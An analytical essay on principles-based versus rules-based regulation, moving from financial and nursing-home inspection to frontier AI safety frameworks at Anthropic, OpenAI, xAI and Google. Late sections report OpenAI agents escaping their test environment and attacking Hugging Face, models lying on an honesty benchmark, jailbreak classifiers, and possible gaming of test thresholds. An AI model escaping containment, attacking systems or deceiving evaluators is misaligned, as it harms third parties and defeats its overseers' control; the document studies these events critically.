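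Black argues that principles can also produce the opposite of what their supporters want, and describes seven such paradoxes.

| Area | What principles can do | How they can have the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Leave room for circumstances | Officials settle on a precise reading that the text does not contain |
| Communication | State the purpose in plain words | Guidance multiplies, and lawyers read the words differently from regulators |
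| Compliance | Let firms choose their own methods | Uncertain firms play safe and end up doing the same things |
| Enforcement | Reach misconduct that nobody foresaw | Weak enforcement makes principles empty, and harsh enforcement makes firms demand rules |
| Internal management | Give compliance staff a larger role | Staff with little influence or expertise are overloaded |
| Ethics | Encourage firms to ask what is right | Firms weigh the cost of being caught |
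| Trust | Help firms and regulators to trust each other | They work only where some trust already exists |

The ethical paradox is the least obvious. A firm that has to interpret a vague duty may get it wrong, and consultants advised firms to manage this risk like any other business risk, by deciding how much of it to accept. Breaking the principle then becomes an option. Black points out that lawyers and auditors think this way under detailed rules too, and leaves open whether principles make it worse.

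### How principles drift back into box-ticking

Suppose a firm sells savings plans to retired people and has a duty to treat them fairly. Its managers believe the plan is fair, but they know that if the market falls, an examiner may judge the sale by how it turned out. British firms had reason to worry about this because an earlier regulator had used broad duties about suitable advice to order a review of personal pensions that firms had been misselling for years without any official action. Critics accused the regulator of changing the rules retrospectively.

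So the firm asks what "fairly" means. The FSA answered such questions with case studies, examples of good and poor practice, and many speeches and papers. Compliance officers and their lawyers searched every speech for hints of a change. One example of good practice might be a questionnaire about the customer's attitude to risk, which she signs before buying.

The questionnaire is only an example, but the firm treats it as compulsory. The FSA's policy on industry guidance that it had confirmed shows why a firm might do this. The FSA described such guidance as a "shield" and not a "sword", meaning that following it would help protect a firm and ignoring it would not count against one. But a firm that devised a better method would lose that protection, so a cautious lawyer would tell it to use the questionnaire.

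Other firms do the same, often because they hire the same advisers. A relatively small group of consultants sold systems for treating customers fairly, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive ones. The firm also starts to keep more records, filing every questionnaire and minuting every meeting where fairness is mentioned. It does this because the FSA expected firms to show that they had put customers' interests at the centre of designing, marketing and selling each product.

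Finally, an examiner arrives to judge whether the firm treats people fairly. To do that, he would have to ask customers what they thought they were buying. But he can check the questionnaires in an afternoon, much as Power's visiting auditor can check a hospital's records but not its surgery. Once he asks for the questionnaires, every firm that hears about it knows to have them ready. A salesman can now sell the plan to a woman who does not understand it, as long as she signs. Following the procedure more strictly would not protect her, and if the salesman doesn't ask what she understood because he has her signature, the procedure has replaced his judgment.

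The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Black documents the fear, the requests for guidance and the role of consultants, but noted in 2008 that nobody had yet studied in detail what firms did internally to treat customers fairly. The examiner's reliance on paperwork is an inference from how audits work elsewhere. The FSA also reviewed products from design through to after the sale, which was much more intrusive than ordinary inspection, so some examiners may have looked beyond the files.

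How regulators punish mistakes affects how far the drift goes. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that principles cannot survive if every minor breach brings a penalty, because firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Harsh and unpredictable enforcement can turn principles into box-ticking even if nobody rewrites them. The bank officer in the house purchase example faces the same problem.

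After the financial crisis, the FSA lost its enthusiasm for the label "principles-based" and began to call itself "outcomes-focused", but it kept all eleven principles. Hector Sants, its chief executive, wanted supervisors to be braver, more intrusive and quicker to anticipate the results of firms' decisions. Critics blamed the crisis on principles because they had relied on firms to behave responsibly, but detailed rules did not perform particularly well either. The crisis is therefore poor evidence for choosing between principles and rules, though it does suggest that leaving judgment to firms is dangerous when the regulator exercises little of its own.

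### Nursing homes, Norwegian companies and bank reports

The best evidence that broad principles can work comes from nursing home inspections. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home be "homelike". By 1986, American inspectors had to check more than 500 federal standards, and most had to check over a thousand once state rules were included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how consistently inspectors in the two countries applied their standards. They had expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable.

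In 50 Australian homes, an experienced nurse inspected at the same time as the official team and rated the home separately. On the "homelike" standard, she and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes before they compared notes. Their overall scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency. In an American study of 20 homes, state and federal teams recorded 437 faults between them and agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team cited a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. The best American result was 58% agreement, from two teams inspecting at the same time.

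These percentages exaggerate the difference because they measure different things. Suppose two teams check the same 100 items and each find five faults, with only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 items, but on only one of the nine faults that either team found, or 11%. The Australian figures measure agreement on all items, while most of the American ones measure agreement on faults. This can't explain the whole difference, because the Australian homes failed many of the standards and the inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes.

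Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the United States and Australia and thought they saw why precision had backfired. American inspectors couldn't keep 500 standards in mind, so they noticed a problem, searched for a regulation to file it under, and then ticked "met" for the remaining standards without discussing them. Australian teams had only 31 standards and could discuss the evidence on each. The long list also gave American inspectors more discretion, because they could choose whether to issue no citations or three for the same problem.

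One case from New York comes close to crowding out in the strict sense. The protocol required inspectors to judge from a patient's chart whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector also watched staff treat the patient and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse, which she would have missed if she had followed the protocol exactly. The officials who evaluated the system counted this as an error because she had done more than the protocol required.

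Nursing home managers had learned to use inspection protocols to their advantage. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game," one told the researchers. Managers also said they could satisfy most inspectors with a paper trail that matched the inspection forms. Australian inspectors relied more on what residents said, which was harder to prepare in advance.

Inspections can be consistent and still miss problems. Because a rule required American inspectors to check for medication errors, they often found that staff made mistakes with 10% or more of the medicines they gave out. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accepted that the Australian process might reliably find only the problems that a superficial inspection exposes, and they wanted Australia to adopt some of the American checks. Their samples were small, and they suspected that inspectors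 in different Australian states applied the standards differently.

The Australian standards also had unusual support. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on what the standards meant. The principles worked among people who already largely agreed about them, which fits Black's paradox of trust. A regulator that copied only the wording might not get the same result.

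Norwegian experience is less encouraging. Størkersen and colleagues (2020), in *How deregulation can become overregulation*, found that companies' internal bureaucracy grew after the authorities deregulated. The drift sequence predicts this, because a company that must show it has met a broad aim has to write the procedures that the state no longer writes. Clients and insurers may also ask for such documents, so deregulation may not be the only cause. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a reform by the length of the official rulebook. The FSA, for example, cut its own money-laundering rules to two pages and then relied on an industry group's guidance, which the deleted rules had mostly repeated.

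A third comparison comes from banking. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told countries to let banks concentrate on their highest risks. One aim was to reduce the number of suspicious activity reports, but it kept rising. Countries that score higher in reviews of how closely they follow this approach also file more reports. Banks may be unsure what counts as low risk and report borderline cases to be safe. But countries that score well may also supervise their banks more strictly or detect more crime, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. It is still a reason for caution about the 2026 American proposal, which would give banks similar freedom to decide which customers are risky.

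These cases suggest that the wording of the law matters less than what inspectors examine and how they treat honest mistakes. Australia's vague standards worked reasonably well because inspectors asked residents about their lives. If inspectors had instead asked each home for its policy on dignity, the homes would probably have responded by writing policies.

### The dispute over frontier AI

Frontier AI laws mostly let developers write their own safety frameworks. CSIS finds that modest American bills that match existing industry practice have become law, while the most demanding bills have failed. People who study these laws disagree about whether letting developers write their own frameworks will lead to better judgment or emptier documents.

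Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, want regulators to start with principles and become more specific over time. A principle might say that AI systems should be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and lead to box-ticking. They also argue that developers are in the best position to improve safety practices while those practices are new and the risks are poorly understood. Their proposal depends on regulators closely overseeing how developers apply the principles and urgently building up the expertise to do so. By the logic of the drift sequence, principles without expert supervisors would also lead to box-ticking.

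Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, defends California's SB 53 on similar grounds. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports his argument that the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. If he is right, a law that named particular tests would keep developers running them after they had stopped being informative. Under SB 53, developers' frameworks should instead become more detailed and useful as the science improves, without anyone requiring it.

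Gallagher, who writes for a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. But she argues that standards the companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest, because a company with stricter standards than its rivals will fall behind them. She predicts almost the reverse of what Ball does: commitments will become fewer and vaguer, and developers will find them easy to keep. An outside audit wouldn't reveal the problem, because the auditor would truthfully report that the developer had done everything it promised.

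The drift sequence suggests that both of them may be partly right, because a firm that fears being judged in hindsight behaves differently when it writes its own framework. British financial firms wanted more detailed guidance from the regulator, since following it protected them. Under SB 53, the same fear gives developers a reason to make short, vague promises, because the state can enforce what they write. Developers might still produce extensive records to prove that they had kept those promises.

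Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. Her model is American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. She also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to decide how to achieve them. Either arrangement would stop developers from setting themselves easy tests. It would not necessarily prevent box-ticking, since Enron collapsed under accounting rules that an independent board had written. Private bodies that compete for developers' business might also compete to be lenient, unless the government checked the outcomes itself.

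CSIS reports that Illinois requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while California asks them only to disclose whether they did. If evaluators in Illinois only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, Gallagher would expect good results but little safety. Schuett and colleagues' argument implies that evaluators, like regulators, would need enough expertise to question whether the framework itself is adequate. High compliance would be consistent with all three positions, so researchers would also need to track whether the promises were becoming more or less demanding.

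## How commitments affected risk assessment at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework and dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day. He had worked with METR on the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's framework. His defence is the fullest inside account of how a safety framework can hinder safety work.

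### The policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a frontier safety framework. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required stronger barriers against theft of the model's weights and against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

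The policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying the model if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that a footnote qualified this. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could do so if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

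The policy's deadlines sometimes conflicted with good assessment. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways the company had fallen short of the letter of the rules by October 2024. One set of evaluations was three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. But some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out those abilities, and following the policy more strictly would have improved them.

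### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the old commitments are now only recommendations to the industry.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required, and in place since May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
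| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Expected at the next level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy also requires regular public Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from the company's models. A separate document covers the company's legal obligations.

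Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest in early November.

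### Jailbreaks and security

Karnofsky thinks the old commitments had some value, and his best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy required robust protection. The classifiers also needed work from many busy teams. Engineers had to build them into live products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked and with partners who ran the models on other platforms. Karnofsky thinks that without a published goal supported by senior managers, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

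Documentation also helped. Anthropic wrote a report on its safeguards to show that it met ASL-3. Karnofsky worked on it and found that collecting the evidence in one place revealed the weakest points. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a classifier, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The duty to produce a record made people think about the hazard rather than crowding out that thinking.

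The success was incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's second Risk Report, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Staff may have relaxed out of false assurance because the company had declared the safeguards active, but the gap could also have come from a simple failure to check. Karnofsky himself is unsure that protection against this kind of misuse deserved all the effort it received.

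Karnofsky considers the effect on security mixed, and it is his main evidence that the commitments diverted effort from other work. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security staff and capacity, which he welcomes. It also concentrated their work on a few measures, above all limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, which would make it hard for a thief to copy the very large files that hold a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. His suspicion is informed, but he gives no figures for staff time or unrepaired weaknesses to support it.

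He also warns that people who must carry out a requirement they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and forget its spirit. Of the four mechanisms, this is closest to false assurance, since outsiders may take formal compliance as proof of protection. He describes this as a general risk and gives no clear case at Anthropic, but the security standard shows how it could happen. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even skilled employees with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought the standard was much easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anyone who still held the stricter interpretation would have overestimated how secure the weights were.

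### Why the next level put pressure on the findings

Karnofsky thinks preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5 failed. People generally understood these levels to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps stopping such attackers from jailbreaking the models. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the defences in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its own highest security standard was not currently possible to meet.

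The urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. As Karnofsky describes it, staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not apply soon. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, and such pressure can distort assessments.

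Honest people can yield to such pressure by asking for more proof. Suppose staff put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at p. Missing a real crossing would cost the company H, and needless safeguards would cost it C. Declaring a crossing is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose that missing a real crossing would cause $1 billion of harm (H). If the safeguards cost $50 million, the company should declare a crossing whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 5%. If a declaration means a pause that costs $10 billion, the chance has to exceed about 91%. Given the same test results, staff who put the chance at 50% would declare a crossing in the first case and deny one in the second.

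More capable models can do more harm, which should raise H and make a declaration more likely. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, while the losses from a pause would fall mostly on the company itself. A company that weighed only its own losses would therefore set the threshold for a declaration too high.

The science of evaluation is inexact enough for commitments to influence risk assessments. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

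In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This fits the calculation, since the company leaned towards caution when it was able to implement the safeguards.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out this capability was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. This suggests that staff were still thinking about the danger even after finding that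 the rule did not apply.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate for the conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk, and the report counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence supported it. An error in the convenient direction could come from distorted assessment or from ordinary carelessness. The Risk Report also came out alongside version 3.0, so the old commitments may not explain its faults.

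Karnofsky says the old policy distorted risk assessment every day, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Both could be true if the pressure affected what people worked on and how they argued, but not what they concluded. His account is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed but weak evidence that it made judgment worse. He also isn't impartial, since he had pushed for the change for a year, works for the company, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. However, his admission that his colleagues had a strong reason to understate danger is somewhat more credible because it reflects poorly on his employer.

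### The critics' replies

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise once keeping it became expensive. Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit in the AI safety community, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, whether Anthropic paused would depend on whether its leaders thought it a good idea at the time. Other critics said that people had relied on the promise when they chose where to work.

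Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. But he says these policies were meant to speed up work on safeguards, test ideas for regulation and build agreement about the risks, and that a unilateral pause was never a main goal. He had always expected the first version to change a great deal. He also thinks a company that cared little about safety would abandon a pause commitment when it had to pause. Critics pointed to his earlier description of such policies, which said developers would delay a model if necessary. The same piece also proposed escape clauses.

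Critics argue that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its models, someone else should judge them. Easing the consequences of a "yes" removes the temptation, but it also removes the protection that the "yes" was supposed to trigger. In the calculation above, an outside evaluator who would lose nothing from a pause could weigh its downsides against the harm to everyone, so the company could get an honest finding without abandoning the pause. However, the company would have to let outsiders see its most sensitive data and accept an answer it disliked.

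Karnofsky agrees that the public can't leave safety to the companies, and he wants outside reviews. He opposed requiring them immediately because Anthropic had almost no experience of them, few reviewers were both expert and free of conflicts of interest, and an unfair reviewer could make damaging claims that the company could not rebut without revealing secrets. These reasons support introducing outside review carefully, but they don't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment first. His separate argument about rivals might show that.

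In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post on the August report, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when a particular crossing seems harmless. He reasons that people rushing to release a model will find reasons why the rule should not apply, and that a commitment is useful because it holds at that moment. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a decision is pending, and he thinks companies should accept some real disadvantages to keep a promise that now looks foolish. Karnofsky answers that AI changes so quickly that a company may bind itself to the wrong action.

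### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, though they had never thought a pause likely. A pause would be a credible warning because the company would have to make a sacrifice, while a company that published a report admitting high risk and then carried on would attract much less attention. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

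In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and either fall behind its rivals or use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer this last option to keeping a commitment that the company would not follow in practice. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and they value its new reporting on models it uses only internally.

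They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys highly capable models. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

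According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and met its non-binding goal of matching the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. It finished in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. This early result of the new approach supports Karnofsky's view that a public, achievable target can motivate people without the threat of a pause. It also shows the approach's weakness, since Anthropic chose the goal and made the comparison itself.

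### A threshold met in November 2026

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to report danger honestly once a finding no longer triggered drastic consequences. The threshold for automated AI research soon provided a partial test of this. Under version 3.1, one way to meet the threshold was for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research.

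By July the company had made this threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that month requires that a continuing trend "seems likely" to produce still faster progress, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the new text also compares progress with the fastest extended period the company had seen without significant help from AI. These changes may be sensible clarifications, but they also show that a company can make a finding easier to defend by redefining what it has to establish.

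In August Anthropic reported that its models had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than before. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two but described a factor above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

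On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Karnofsky can cite this as support, because under the old policy a similar finding would have called for safeguards he thought unattainable. But the capabilities had also advanced, and companies that sell shares face legal penalties for misleading investors. METR had also published its review and a wider assessment of the company's research five days before the prospectus. Because the milder consequences and outside scrutiny came at the same time, the episode can't show which of them made the company more candid. Outsiders also can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

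On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. The company held back releases without the old commitment, which counts against the fear that it would do so only if it had bound itself in advance. But it also decided for itself when to stop and what to keep building in the meantime, and critics had wanted a rule or an outsider to make those decisions.

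## Signs of box-ticking in AI developers' safety frameworks

Karnofsky could describe how a framework affected decisions at Anthropic because he worked there. Outsiders have to infer this from what developers publish and release. Possible signs of box-ticking include a document that a company wrote for the regulator and rarely uses in its decisions, and a reading of a rule that follows its wording but misses its purpose. Others are a test score just inside a limit and old evaluations that a developer reuses for a model that has changed.

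Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company may need a separate legal document because a statute requires different content from the company's own policy. Some rules really are ambiguous, and some scores fall near a limit by chance. Repeating every test after a trivial update would take time that staff could spend on new dangers.

Gallagher gives an example of each sign. She draws on The Midas Project, which tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. She is a critic of the companies but reports what each said in its defence.

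### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law.

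Gallagher objects that the legal document is much thinner. It sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the state can enforce only a vague document, while Anthropic remains free to change its more detailed voluntary policy. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored that policy instead of the compliance framework for that reason.

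Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its implied commitment to pause, which was in the document that the law did not make binding. The company announced the change, but SB 53 gave the state little power over it.

Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the legal document may also have protected judgment. If the policy had been the legal document, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to remove anything the company might fail to do. The hospital Power describes did something similar when it set up an office to satisfy the auditors and let its surgeons work as before. California could still ask for more detail in the legal document. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of detail in a framework among the choices the state faces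 as it puts the law into practice.

### Rules that turned out not to apply

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework.

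OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could work alone on long tasks. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it can work alone for days than if it needs constant instructions. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On its reading, the duty begins only when the company establishes that a model has this autonomy, which it cannot yet measure well, so uncertainty about the danger counts in favour of release.

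xAI made a simpler argument. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, because they act as well as talk.

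xAI had already dropped some stricter limits. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, a month later, left those thresholds out. A draft is not a promise, and xAI may have had technical reasons to change it. Still, a threshold that disappears soon after a model passes it gives outsiders little reason to trust the ones that remain.

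### A score of 49%

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the same benchmark and so passed. A score this close to the limit could be luck. It could also mean that staff had adjusted the model or the test until it passed.

Suppose a model would lie on 51% of an honesty test's questions in the long run. On a set of 1,000 questions, it would score below 50% about 26% of the time by chance. A developer that tested the model on five fresh sets and published the lowest score would have a 78% chance of reporting a pass. Nothing Gallagher reports suggests that xAI did this, and a single score is not enough to show it. A series of models scoring 48% or 49% would be better evidence.

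The limit is a bigger problem than the score. A model that lies on 49% of questions is hardly safer than one that lies on 51%, and few people would call either honest. In August 2026, Anthropic came close to its threshold for automated AI research without meeting it, but the company declared the threshold met only three months later.

### Old evaluations for a new Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, the Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

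When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The company later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days the public had only Gemini 3 Pro's results.

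A jump in puzzle-solving shows that a model has changed enough for old results to need checking, even though it does not prove that the model has become better at designing weapons. The Nimrod's safety record had the same weakness, because part of it predated the aircraft's permanent refuelling equipment. If Google did run more tests before the launch, though, its only failure may have been in what it told the public.

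### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed that its models had done this. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

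The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing these models, though it had assured the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company responded that it took misalignment seriously and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

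According to Pho, California said the attack fell short of SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. OpenAI could therefore have met the law's reporting duty without telling the state that it had lost control of its models.

### Breaches, weak standards and displaced judgment

The table applies the test for telling crowding out from ordinary rule-breaking to each case.

| Case | Would stricter adherence have reduced the danger? | Did the procedure displace judgment? | Best description |
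|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Probably not, if it contains few binding safeguards | No sign of it | Weak standard |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, if the critics read the rule correctly | Possibly, if staff debated the wording and not the hazard | Alleged breach |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, since xAI would not have released it | No sign of it | Alleged breach |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | No, since it passed | Possibly, if the pass reassured staff | Weak standard |
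| Updated Deep Think | Yes, if Google skipped evaluations it had promised | Possibly, if the old results reassured staff | Alleged breach |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, if the state's allegations are correct | No sign of it | Alleged breach, and a weak reporting rule |

Grok 4.1 comes closest to a case of a rule crowding out judgment. xAI's staff may have stopped worrying about the model's honesty once it scored under the 50% limit, which would be false assurance. But nobody outside the company knows what they discussed before the release, and they might have worried just as little without a limit.

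Gallagher blames most of this on competition, arguing that developers give way on a commitment when it would delay a model. If she is right, commercial pressure displaced judgment, and the disputes over wording came afterwards, when the companies had to explain themselves. None of the cases includes evidence on whether paperwork takes safety staff away from looking for hazards, such as the hours they spend on each.

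### What the frameworks score

Individual disputes may give a misleading picture, so some researchers grade whole frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for one it addresses moderately, and 100% for one it addresses in an exemplary way. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

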